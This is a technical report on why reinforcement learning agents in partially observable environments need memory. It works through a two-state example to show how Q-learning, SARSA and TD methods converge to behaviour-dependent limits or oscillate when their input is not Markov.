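# Why reinforcement learning under partial observability needs memory, and what memory does for convergence guarantees

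## The Markov property and how an observation fails it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Much of its theory consists of convergence guarantees, which are proofs that a particular learning algorithm, run for long enough under stated conditions, settles on the best possible behaviour. The classical proofs assume that the program sees its complete situation at every step. A robot with one forward-facing camera sees only part of its situation, as does a program that watches a video game one frame at a time. The usual remedy is to give the learner some memory of what it has seen and done. How much of the theory this restores depends on what the memory holds.

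### Decisions with a visible state

The learner is the *agent*, and everything outside it is the *environment*. Time runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the environment is in some *state* $S_t$ and the agent picks an *action* $A_t$. One step later the agent receives a *reward* $R_{t+1}$, which is a single number, and the environment is in a new state $S_{t+1}$. The agent's aim is to make the *return* as large as possible on average:

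$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward matters.

A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The *value function* $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from starting in $s$ and following $\pi$. The *Q-function* $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. An agent that knows the Q-function of the best policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

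All of this becomes tractable under one assumption, the *Markov property*: given the present state and action, the past adds nothing to the prediction of the next state and reward. Machado, in *CMPUT 365 Introduction to RL*, a University of Alberta lecture course, writes it as an equation that must hold at every step and for every possible past:

$$\Pr(R_{t+1}, S_{t+1} \mid S_0, A_0, R_1, \dots, S_t, A_t) = \Pr(R_{t+1}, S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$$

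The equation covers two predictions at once. Summing over rewards gives the condition for the next state, and summing over next states gives the condition for the reward:

$$\Pr(S_{t+1} \mid S_0, A_0, R_1, \dots, S_t, A_t) = \Pr(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$$

$$\Pr(R_{t+1} \mid S_0, A_0, R_1, \dots, S_t, A_t) = \Pr(R_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$$

It is worth keeping the two apart, because a signal can pass one and fail the other.

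A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a decision problem whose state has the Markov property and is visible to the agent. Specifying one requires only the states, the actions, the probabilities $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ of each next state and reward, and the discount factor.

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans. Its state is the battery level, high or low. A search that begins on a low battery leaves the battery low with some fixed probability, and otherwise runs it flat, for a reward of −3. The state is Markov because this probability doesn't depend on what the robot did earlier. A real battery would probably violate this assumption, since a robot that has searched ten times since its last charge is likely to be nearer to empty than one that has searched once, even if both gauges read "low". Replacing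 the two-level gauge with an exact charge reading may well restore the property. The chapter treats the Markov property as a restriction on the state, not on the decision process. The state has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

The value function shows why the theory leans on this so heavily. Since $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$, the value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it:

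$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma v_\pi(s')\,\bigr]$$

This is the Bellman equation. Its last term uses one number, $v_\pi(s')$, for the expected return from $s'$, whatever route the agent took to get there. This is valid only if the route doesn't affect that expected return. If it does, no single number is right for every visit to $s'$, and an algorithm that learns values by plugging one estimate into another will use the same estimate for visits with different expected returns.

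An MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so a policy that also uses memory of the past can't do better.

### Decisions with a hidden state

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, keeps the MDP and hides its state. The mathematical framework goes back to Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*; operations researchers later coined the acronym. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, the paper that did much to bring the model into artificial intelligence, define it by adding two items to the MDP's list. One is a set of possible observations. The other is an observation function, so that a POMDP has two sets of probabilities:

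- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, for moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- observation probabilities $O(o \mid s', a)$, for seeing $o$ after taking action $a$ and landing in state $s'$.

Rewards still depend on the hidden state. The agent's aim is unchanged, but at each step it receives an observation $O_t$ where it used to receive $S_t$. (Some authors let the observation depend on the state alone. This costs no generality, because one can always make the last action part of the state.)

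The hidden state is still Markov, but the agent cannot see it, and what the agent can see need not be Markov. An observation fails to be Markov whenever an earlier observation or action would improve the prediction of what comes next.

The observation may leave out a variable. For example, a single video frame shows a ball's position but not its velocity. Suppose the ball is at column 10 and moves two columns per step. It will move to column 12 if it came from column 8, and to column 8 if it came from column 12, but the current frame is identical in both cases. Position and velocity together would make a state, and two consecutive frames supply both, which is why agents for Atari games have commonly received a stack of recent frames as input.

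The sensor may be noisy. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example with two states and a sensor that is right 80% of the time. Assume for simplicity that the state never changes and that both states are equally likely at the start. After one reading of "state 1", there is an 80% chance that the true state is state 1. If the reading before it was also "state 1", the chance rises to 94%, but if it was "state 2", the two readings cancel and the chance is 50%. The chance that the next reading is "state 1" also differs, at 76% in the first case and 50% in the second. The latest reading is the same in both cases but the prediction is not, so the reading cannot be a Markov state.

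Different states may also look alike. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that acts only on its most recent observation, and they note that this means performing the same action in every location that looks the same. This problem is called perceptual aliasing. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a paper on systems of several learning agents, points out that knowing the optimal policy would not help here, because the policy prescribes one action for each state and the agent cannot tell which state it is in.

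Strictly speaking, the ball is also a case of aliasing, since "column 10, moving right" and "column 10, moving left" produce the same picture. For this reason, Spaan counts only two sources of partial observability. In practice, the cases differ in how far back the missing information lies. For the ball, it is one frame back. For a robot that rode a lift to one of several identical floors, the last useful observation may have been the floor number by the lift door, several hundred steps ago.

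Sometimes the observation is enough to predict the next observation but not the reward. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2022), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, point out that merely delaying the reward can turn an MDP into a POMDP, because the current reward then depends on what the agent saw or did earlier. They describe such problems as POMDPs disguised as MDPs.

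### History and agent state

There is a summary of the past that is always Markov, and it is the past itself. The *history* is everything the agent has observed and done so far:

$$H_t = (O_1, A_1, O_2, A_2, \dots, A_{t-1}, O_t)$$

Ni and colleagues also include the rewards received in the history. With or without rewards, the Markov property holds by construction. The next history is $H_t$ with an action and an observation added, and $H_t$ already contains every earlier history, so conditioning on earlier ones adds no information. In this sense any POMDP is an MDP whose states are histories.

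Using the full history as the state has almost no practical value, because the history grows by one entry at every step. With only two possible observations and two actions, there are $2^{39}$ different histories at step 20, or about 550 billion. A worse problem for the convergence proofs is that no history occurs twice in an unbroken run, since each is longer than the one before. The guarantee for Q-learning, the standard algorithm for learning a Q-function from experience, requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, which is impossible in such a run because the agent visits each state at most once.

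So the problem is one of summarising. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, set it up in a way that covers nearly every method in use. An *agent state* $Z_t$ is any summary of the history that the agent updates step by step and acts on. It starts from the first observation and then depends only on its own previous value, the new observation and the last action:

$$Z_1 = \phi_0(O_1), \qquad Z_{t+1} = \phi(Z_t, O_{t+1}, A_t)$$

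The update function $\phi$ determines what the agent remembers. If $\phi$ keeps only the last few observations, the agent state is a *window*. If $\phi$ is a recurrent neural network, the agent state is the network's internal activity. If $\phi$ applies Bayes' rule to a known model of the environment, the agent state is the *belief state*, a probability distribution over the hidden states.

Nothing in the definition makes an agent state Markov. Sinha and Mahajan reserve the term *information state* for one that meets two conditions:

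$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1} \mid H_t, A_t] = \hat r(Z_t, A_t)$$

$$\Pr(Z_{t+1} \mid H_t, A_t) = \hat P(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t, A_t)$$

Here $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ are the same functions at every step. Under the first condition, the summary predicts the expected reward as well as the full history does, and under the second, it predicts its own next value equally well. When both hold, an agent that acts on $Z_t$ alone can do as well as one that uses its full history. The second condition is weak on its own because the summary has to predict only itself. A summary that retains nothing from the history meets it trivially but fails the first condition.

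### The two-state example

A small problem from *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) illustrates all of this. The paper uses it to show that confusing just two states can reduce an agent's return by an arbitrarily large amount. The problem has two actions, A and B, and two hidden states, 1a and 1b, which both produce the same observation, X. The paper's rewards are $+R$ and $-R$; the calculations here use $R = 1$, a discount factor of 0.9, and an even chance of starting in either state.

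| Hidden state | Action | Reward | Next hidden state | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | A | −1 | 1a | X |
| 1a | B | +1 | 1b | X |
| 1b | A | +1 | 1a | X |
| 1b | B | −1 | 1b | X |

The agent earns +1 whenever it switches states and −1 whenever it stays put. If it could see the state, it would play B in 1a and A in 1b, collect +1 at every step, and have a return of 10. In 1a, the optimal Q-values are therefore $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$ for B and $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$ for A, since both assume optimal play after the first action. In 1b the two values are swapped. The agent sees X in both states, so its observation doesn't tell it which action is better.

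The observation X perfectly predicts the next observation, which is always X, but it cannot predict the reward. Suppose the agent is about to play B. The reward is always +1 if its previous action was A and −1 if its previous action was B. The current observation is X in both cases, so predicting the reward requires knowing the previous action.

Stacking observations does not help at all. A stack of the last four is (X, X, X, X) whatever the agent has done, and a stack of the last four thousand is no better. (A complete record of observations does have a length, so it works as a clock, and an agent that plays A on odd steps and B on even ones can exploit that. A stack of fixed size has no clock once it is full, and while an agent is exploring with random actions the clock gives no clue to the state anyway.)

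The last action, by contrast, determines the hidden state. In the table, A ends in 1a from either starting point, and B ends in 1b. An agent that remembers only its last action therefore knows the hidden state from the second step onward, and does best by alternating between A and B. This memory is an agent state with three values, "start", "A" and "B", and it meets both of Sinha and Mahajan's conditions. The expected reward is 0 at the start, +1 for an action that differs from the remembered one and −1 for a repeat, and the next value of the memory is the action the agent takes now. The POMDP therefore reduces exactly to a three-state MDP.

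The history must therefore include actions, though descriptions of memory in reinforcement learning often leave them out. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026), for instance, describes the task as estimating the hidden state from the observations seen so far. In the two-state example, an agent that explores at random could do this forever without learning anything about which state it is in.

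A small change to the problem breaks this result. Singh and colleagues mention a variant in which staying put occasionally fails. With a small probability $\epsilon$, action A in state 1a moves the agent to 1b, and action B in 1b moves it to 1a. After an A, the agent is certain to be in 1a if it came from 1b, but has only probability $1 - \epsilon$ of being there if it was already in 1a. Which case applies depends on earlier events, so the last action is no longer a Markov summary, though it is still an excellent one when $\epsilon$ is small. Most summaries that people use in practice also fail to be Markov, some by a wider margin.

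### The claim

Morad, Liwicki and colleagues (2023) give the standard argument for memory in the introduction to *Reinforcement Learning with Fast and Forgetful Memory*, which presents a new memory model. They write that with memory, one can "summarize the trajectory into a Markov state estimate", thereby "extending convergence guarantees from traditional RL approaches to POMDPs". Their "trajectory" is what this report calls the history.

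Morad and colleagues cite Kaelbling and colleagues for this, but that paper is about planning, where the agent starts with a complete and correct model of the environment and computes a policy from it. The agent uses the same model to calculate its summary, the belief state, which is therefore exactly Markov. Morad and colleagues have no such model, and their summary comes from a neural network that trains alongside the policy on data the policy generates.

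A Markov summary always exists, because the full history is one. In the two-state example, a single remembered action is another. But the claim also requires training to find such a summary, or something close enough to one. The convergence proofs must also still hold when a learned summary replaces a fixed state that the agent can see, even though the summary is only roughly Markov and keeps changing while the agent learns from it.

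## What Q-learning converges to when its input is not Markov

Q-learning is a good algorithm on which to test the claim, because its guarantee in an MDP is strong and the proof is short enough to follow. The agent keeps a table with one estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action. After every step it adjusts the estimate for the pair it has just tried:

$$Q_{t+1}(S_t,A_t) = Q_t(S_t,A_t) + \alpha_t\Bigl[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_t(S_{t+1},a') - Q_t(S_t,A_t)\Bigr]$$

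The bracketed term is the difference between a target and the old estimate. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, which the agent looks up in its own table. Updating one value estimate from another, instead of from the full observed return, is called *bootstrapping*. The *step size* $\alpha_t$ sets how far the estimate moves toward the target, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

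### The guarantee in an MDP

In an MDP with bounded rewards, the table converges with probability 1 to the optimal Q-function if three conditions hold:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and each pair has its own entry in the table.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The step sizes for each pair shrink, but not too fast: their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite.

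Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet the last condition, and they make each estimate a plain average of the targets so far. With a constant step size the estimate would keep fluctuating, and with 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on it could stall before reaching the correct value. *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with $\epsilon$-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) dates the first proofs to the early 1990s.

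Under this theorem, the estimates converge to the optimal Q-function, so taking the highest-valued action in each state is optimal. The limit doesn't depend on the *behaviour policy*, the policy that generates the data during learning, provided that policy keeps trying every action in every state. Singh and colleagues count this as one of the algorithm's big advantages, since the agent can learn the right values even while following a poor policy.

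The proof rests on an operator $H$, which turns one table into another:

$$(HQ)(s,a) = \sum_{s',r} p(s',r \mid s,a)\Bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr]$$

The optimal Q-function is the only table that $H$ leaves unchanged. For any two tables, $H$ brings the largest difference between them down by a factor of at least $\gamma$, because the maximum of a list of numbers can't move further than the numbers themselves do:

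$$\max_{s,a}\bigl|(HQ)(s,a) - (HQ')(s,a)\bigr| \le \gamma \max_{s,a}\bigl|Q(s,a) - Q'(s,a)\bigr|$$

Mathematicians call such an operator a contraction. With $\gamma = 0.9$, if a table's worst error is 10, one application of $H$ reduces it to at most 9, and 22 applications reduce it to less than 1.

Q-learning can't apply $H$ directly, since it doesn't know the probabilities $p$. It sees one sampled reward and one sampled next state, so its target is $(HQ_t)(S_t,A_t)$ plus noise. The noise averages out over many visits because its expected value is zero given everything that has happened so far:

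$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_t(S_{t+1},a') \,\Big|\, S_0, A_0, R_1, \dots, S_t, A_t\Bigr] = (HQ_t)(S_t,A_t)$$

This step uses the Markov property. The expectation must be conditioned on the whole past because the table $Q_t$ depends on it, but only the current state and action appear on the right-hand side. If earlier events still helped predict the next state or reward, the left-hand side would vary between visits to the same state, and no single operator on the right could equal it.

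In the two-state example, the reward for B depends entirely on the previous action. A table with one entry for (X, B) therefore receives some targets with a reward of +1 and others with a reward of −1, and the entry's value depends on how often each occurs.

### A fixed agent state under a fixed behaviour policy

A fixed behaviour policy determines how often each kind occurs. Suppose the agent runs Q-learning on an agent state $Z_t$ as if it were a Markov state, where $Z_t$ takes finitely many values and its update function $\phi$ never changes. Suppose also that the agent always draws its actions from the same behaviour policy $\mu(a \mid z)$.

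The agent state alone need not be Markov, but the pair $(S_t, Z_t)$ of hidden state and agent state is. Given the pair, $\mu$ draws the action from $Z_t$, the environment draws the next hidden state and observation from $S_t$ and the action, and $\phi$ computes $Z_{t+1}$ from $Z_t$, the new observation and the action. Nothing earlier enters at any point. So the pair is a Markov chain on a finite set, and under mild conditions the share of time it spends in each combination settles to a limit. Write $\zeta_\mu(s \mid z)$ for the long-run share of visits to $z$ on which the hidden state is $s$. These shares define an artificial MDP, whose states are the values of the agent state:

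$$r_\mu(z,a) = \sum_s \zeta_\mu(s \mid z)\, r(s,a)$$

$$P_\mu(z' \mid z,a) = \sum_s \zeta_\mu(s \mid z) \Pr\bigl(\phi(z, O_{t+1}, a) = z' \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\bigr)$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in hidden state $s$. The artificial MDP can be pictured as the real environment with one change. Each time the agent arrives at $z$, a new hidden state drawn from $\zeta_\mu(\cdot \mid z)$ replaces the true one. How the agent reached $z$ then has no effect on what happens next, so the Markov property holds.

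Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the optimal Q-function of this artificial MDP, which is the unique solution of

$$Q_\mu(z,a) = r_\mu(z,a) + \gamma \sum_{z'} P_\mu(z' \mid z,a) \max_{a'} Q_\mu(z',a')$$

Singh and colleagues proved the first version of this convergence result in 1994, for an agent whose state is just the current observation and whose step sizes never increase. After a later proof for windows of recent history, *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to any finite agent state that the agent updates recursively, with step sizes equal to one over the number of visits. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) restored the standard MDP step-size condition. Despite its title, the 2023 paper does not fully cover recurrent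 networks, because its theorem treats the update function as given, and in practice a recurrent network's update function changes throughout training.

The proof measures everything against $Q_\mu$. Let $V_\mu(z) = \max_a Q_\mu(z,a)$. When the agent tries $a$ in $z$, its target differs from $Q_\mu(z,a)$ by the sum of three errors:

$$\underbrace{R_{t+1} - r_\mu(z,a)}_{\text{reward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\gamma V_\mu(Z_{t+1}) - \gamma\sum_{z'} P_\mu(z' \mid z,a) V_\mu(z')}_{\text{transition}} \;+\; \underbrace{\gamma \max_{a'} Q_t(Z_{t+1},a') - \gamma V_\mu(Z_{t+1})}_{\text{bootstrapping}}$$

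In an MDP, the reward and transition errors would have expected value zero on every visit. Here they don't, and someone who knew the history could often predict their sign. But they average to zero in the long run, because $r_\mu$ and $P_\mu$ are defined as long-run averages over the chain of hidden and agent states. As the step sizes shrink, the updates average the errors over longer and longer stretches, so the effect of both errors on the table goes to zero. This argument relies on the transition error containing the fixed function $V_\mu$ rather than the table $Q_t$, which is still changing.

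By the same contraction argument, the bootstrapping error is at most $\gamma$ times the worst error now in the table. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the reward and transition errors together contribute less than $e$. If the rest of the table's error exceeds $10e$, the total is less than 1.1 times the rest, so the new bootstrapping error is at most $0.9 \times 1.1 = 0.99$ times the rest. The rest of the error shrinks until it is below $10e$, and then it stays there. Since we can make $e$ as small as we like, the whole error goes to zero.

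Nowhere does this argument refer to the best policy in the real POMDP. It shows that the estimates settle, and it identifies where.

### What the limit is worth

In the two-state example the agent state is the constant X, so the artificial MDP has one state. Let the behaviour policy pick A with probability $p$, regardless of anything else. Since the last action determines the hidden state, that state is 1a for a share $p$ of the time. The averaged rewards are

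$$r_\mu(A) = -p + (1-p) = 1 - 2p, \qquad r_\mu(B) = p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

With $p = 0.9$, these are −0.8 for A and +0.8 for B. The best policy in the artificial MDP always plays B, which gives

$$Q_\mu(B) = \frac{0.8}{1 - 0.9} = 8, \qquad Q_\mu(A) = -0.8 + 0.9 \times 8 = 6.4$$

Q-learning therefore converges to playing B and estimates its return as 8. In the real environment, an agent that always plays B earns +1 at most once and −1 on all other steps. Its return is −8 if it starts in 1a and −10 if it starts in 1b.

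The estimate is partly right, because during learning a B after a run of As earned +1, and most Bs came after an A. The mistake is to assume that future Bs will be played in the same mixture of hidden states, 90% 1a and 10% 1b. Once the agent always plays B, the mixture is 100% 1b. Changing the policy therefore changes what an action does at X, whereas in an MDP it would change only how often the agent visits each state.

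If $p = 0.1$, the result is mirrored, with $Q_\mu(A) = 8$ and $Q_\mu(B) = 6.4$. At $p = 0.5$, both values are 0 and the agent has no preference. An agent that could see the hidden state would learn the values 10 and 8 in all these cases. So the estimates still converge, but the limit is not optimal and depends on the behaviour policy.

Sinha and colleagues measured this dependence in a problem with six hidden states, two observations and two actions, again using the current observation as the agent state. They ran Q-learning 25 times under each of three behaviour policies. The estimates came close to the predicted limits, and the learned policies differed greatly in quality:

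| Chance of action 0 after observation 0 | Chance of action 0 after observation 1 | Return of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.064 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.633 |

The last figure is the best that any deterministic policy of this kind can do, as Sinha and colleagues confirmed by trying them all. They also tested an agent with one table for odd steps and one for even steps, which amounts to adding a two-step clock to the agent state. This raised the best possible return to 6.793, but whether the agent reached it depended on how it explored. One behaviour policy, a two-step cycle, led the agent to that return. The same cycle shifted by one step led to a return of only 0.532, worse than the agent without a clock had got from exploring uniformly. Sinha and colleagues describe the choice of a good periodic behaviour policy as unexplored.

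Many practical algorithms add a bonus for randomness to the reward, so that the learned policy is typically stochastic, which can help in a POMDP. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) shows that the convergence theorem still holds when a smooth maximum replaces the maximum in the update. The table then converges to the solution of the artificial MDP with the bonus included. In the two-state example with $p = 0.9$, the learned values still differ by 1.6 in favour of B. With a weight of 1 on the bonus, the agent would play B about 83% of the time, for an average return of about −4. This is better than the −9 from always playing B, but worse than the 0 from choosing by coin flip. The paper states that it can't guarantee convergence to the best policy the agent state allows.

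### Wrong values without any choice of action

It would be natural to blame the maximum in the Q-learning update, which assumes that the agent will switch to a policy it has never tried. The trouble starts earlier. TD(0) is the simplest bootstrapping method for evaluating a policy that stays fixed. It keeps one value per state and has no maximum:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha_t\bigl[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\bigr]$$

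Singh and colleagues apply it to observations in a problem with six states and five observations, which Richard Sutton described in a personal communication. From state 1, the process moves to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. State 2, say, leads to state 4a and then a payoff of 2, while state 3 leads to state 4b and then a payoff of 0. The agent can tell states 2 and 3 apart, but it observes both 4a and 4b as "4".

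Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and we count only the rewards from one pass. Observation 4 precedes a payoff of 2 half the time and 0 the other half, so TD(0) correctly learns that its average value is 1. But it gives observations 2 and 3 the same value, $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, because both lead to observation 4 with no reward on the way. The correct values are 1.8 for observation 2 and 0 for observation 3. The agent's observations are enough to tell these values apart, but bootstrapping loses the difference because it passes all information about later rewards through a single number for observation 4.

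Longer returns reduce the error. TD($\lambda$) blends the one-step target with targets that include more of the actual rewards, and a larger $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 puts more weight on the longer ones. In this problem it learns $0.9(1+\lambda)$ for state 2 and $0.9(1-\lambda)$ for state 3. At $\lambda = 0.5$, these are 1.35 and 0.45, which are in the right order but are not the right values. Both values are correct only at $\lambda = 1$, where the method uses the full return and no longer bootstraps. Singh and colleagues likewise conclude that, in problems that end in a goal state, averaging complete returns (Monte Carlo evaluation) gives the right values, while TD($\lambda$) with $\lambda$ below 1 generally doesn't.

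### When behaviour follows the estimates

So far the behaviour policy has stayed fixed, but most agents change theirs as they learn. A common rule is $\epsilon$-greedy, which takes the action with the highest estimate with probability $1 - \epsilon$ and a random action otherwise. In an MDP this doesn't change the limit, because the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often and nothing else about its behaviour affects the limit. When the limit does depend on behaviour, there is a feedback loop in which the estimates determine the behaviour, the behaviour determines how often each hidden state occurs, and those frequencies determine the estimates.

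With two actions and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the agent plays its preferred action 90% of the time. If it prefers A in the two-state example, then $p = 0.9$ and its values move toward 6.4 for A and 8 for B, so it will come to prefer B. Then $p = 0.1$, and the preference reverses again. The same happens for every $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, because the action the agent plays less always has the higher limiting value. The agent therefore can't settle on an $\epsilon$-greedy policy with a strict preference.

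SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, has the same problem. It bootstraps from the action the agent takes next instead of from the best one, so it estimates the value of the policy in use, including its exploration. In an MDP, tabular SARSA converges to optimal values if exploration fades out slowly enough. In the two-state example with $p = 0.9$, its estimates approach −6.56 for A and −4.96 for B. These are much more realistic than 6.4 and 8, but B's is still higher, so the preference flips here too.

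*Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Perkins, 2001) gives an example in which the better action is obvious from the returns. The agent first observes A and chooses between two actions. Action 0 leads to observation B, then C, then a reward of +1. Action 1 leads straight to C, then a reward of −1. C corresponds to a different hidden state on each path. With a discount factor of 0.9, action 0 always returns 0.81 and action 1 always returns −0.9.

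Suppose the agent settles on action 0 and tries action 1 10% of the time. Observation C is then followed by +1 on 90% of visits and by −1 on the rest, so its learned value is 0.8. Action 1 reaches C in one step and has a value of 0.72, while action 0 takes two steps and has a value of 0.648, so the agent now prefers action 1. If it settles on action 1 instead, the value of C becomes −0.8. Action 0 then looks better, at −0.648 against −0.72, because its longer route delays the loss. Both Q-learning and SARSA therefore switch forever between a good policy and a bad one. Monte Carlo evaluation would find the better action quickly.

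SARSA can fail to converge even without bootstrapping. A second example in the same report has three states that all look alike and pays more for two different actions in a row than for the same action twice. There, SARSA with $\epsilon$-greedy exploration cannot converge for any $\lambda$, including $\lambda = 1$, as long as $\epsilon$ is small. As in the two-state example, whichever action the agent favours, the other one looks better. Perkins proposes defining an action's value as the return the agent would get if it took that action on every visit to the observation, not just this one. A policy is then stable exactly when no change of action at a single observation would improve it. The agent needs complete episodes to learn these values, and it may end up at a local optimum. In a small grid world with one step of memory, 75 of 100 runs ended at a policy worth 0.62 and the other 25 at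 one worth 0.30. Perkins conjectured, but did not prove, that the algorithm always converges.

Part of the problem is that under $\epsilon$-greedy behaviour, a tiny change in two nearly equal estimates can move an action's probability from 5% to 95%. Perkins and Pendrith (2002), in *On the Existence of Fixed Points for Q-Learning and Sarsa*, proved that if the probabilities instead vary continuously with the estimates, a *fixed point* always exists. A fixed point is a set of estimates that produces behaviour which in turn produces the same estimates. They didn't prove that learning reaches one.

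The two-state example shows why existence isn't enough. Let the agent use the softmax rule, which plays A with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q(A) - Q(B))/\tau}}$$

The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how sharply behaviour responds to the estimates. A low temperature comes close to always playing the better action, and a high one comes close to a coin flip. For any $p$, the learned values differ by $Q(A) - Q(B) = 2(1 - 2p)$. Suppose the agent waits for its estimates to converge, then changes its policy, then waits again. Its next probability of playing A is

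$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(1-2p)/\tau}}$$

The only fixed point is $p = 0.5$. Near it, each round multiplies $p - 0.5$ by about $-1/\tau$. At $\tau = 2$, an agent that starts at $p = 0.9$ moves to 0.31, then 0.59, then 0.45, and converges to 0.5. At $\tau = 0.5$, the fixed point still exists, but the agent ends up alternating between playing A 2% of the time and 98% of the time.

Perkins and Precup proved a general result of this kind in *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration*, for agents that alternate between learning values with SARSA and changing their policy. If every action keeps some minimum probability and behaviour responds weakly enough to changes in the estimates, the sequence of policies converges to a single limit from any starting point. How weak the response must be depends on the environment, which the agent doesn't know. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that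 the limit is good. At $p = 0.5$ in the two-state example, the agent has converged to flipping a coin, with a return of 0, while an agent that remembered its last action would average 9.

Most results on SARSA come from work on function approximation, where the agent sees the MDP's state but shares parameters between states. They apply here because a table indexed by observations is a simple form of function approximation, in which all hidden states that look alike share one entry. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, point out that when SARSA changes its policy at every step, proofs that it converges to a point also require the policy to respond only weakly to changes in the value estimates. With softmax, that can mean a temperature so high that the policy is almost random.

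For agents that respond more sharply, the available guarantee is that the oscillation stays bounded. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* proves this for a version of SARSA that changes its policy only between episodes. Within each episode, the updates move the estimates towards the current policy's fixed point, which may be different in the next episode. There are only finitely many $\epsilon$-greedy policies, so all these fixed points lie in some bounded region, and the estimates end up in a bounded region too. Gordon, who wrote the paper, admits that the bound is too loose to suggest that the estimates are useful. For a table it adds little in any case, since averages of bounded rewards are always bounded.

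Shrinking step sizes don't stop the switching either. Gopalan and Thoppe explain why using a differential inclusion, a tool from control theory that describes motion that may follow any of several directions at a point where the rule of motion jumps. Their analysis assumes that each update draws its state from the long-run distribution of the current policy. Applied to the two-state example with $\epsilon = 0.2$, it shows that A's estimate falls relative to B's while the agent prefers A, and the reverse happens while it prefers B. The estimates therefore move towards the line where they are equal, then slide along it until both settle at −6.4. As they slide, the agent switches preference more and more often by smaller and smaller margins, so its policy never converges even though the estimates do.

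Sinha and colleagues say that their convergence proof doesn't cover $\epsilon$-greedy Q-learning or SARSA, because the proof requires a behaviour policy with settled long-run frequencies. So the positive theorem applies to an agent that doesn't use what it learns to choose actions until learning is over, and few agents in practice work this way.

The feedback loop disappears when the agent state is an information state. In that case $r_\mu$ and $P_\mu$ are the same for every behaviour policy, because the history adds nothing to what $z$ already predicts, and the limit is the optimal Q-function again. If the agent in the two-state example remembers its last action, Q-learning converges to 10 for switching actions and 8 for repeating, whether $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1 and whether or not behaviour follows the estimates. (The value "start" occurs only once in an unbroken run, so the agent never refines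 its estimate there. This affects only the first action.)

In the variant where staying put occasionally fails, suppose it fails 10% of the time and the rewards are unchanged. After an A, the learned value of playing B is 8.97 if the agent explored with $p = 0.9$ and 9.03 if it explored with $p = 0.1$. The learned value again depends on the agent's behaviour, but the difference is less than 1%, and in both cases the agent learns the right policy, which is to alternate.

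## What is lost by acting on the current observation alone

In the two-state example, Q-learning on the observation X can end with a policy that always plays B, for a return of −8 or −10. This is only partly due to the algorithm, because any policy that acts on X alone must treat states 1a and 1b alike, which limits its return. Such a policy is *memoryless*. For each observation, it may have one fixed action (deterministic) or fixed probabilities for the actions (stochastic).

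### The ceiling in the two-state example

A memoryless policy for this problem is a single number, the probability $p$ of playing A. From the second step on, the agent earns +1 if its action differs from the previous one, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$, and −1 otherwise. Its average reward per step is therefore

$$\rho(p) = 2p(1-p) - \bigl[p^2 + (1-p)^2\bigr] = -(2p-1)^2$$

This is never above 0, and it equals 0 only for a fair coin flip.

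| Policy | Long-run reward per step | Return from an even start |
|---|---|---|
| Always A, or always B | −1 | −9 |
| Coin flip | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite of the last action | 1 | 9 |
| Best action for the visible state | 1 | 10 |

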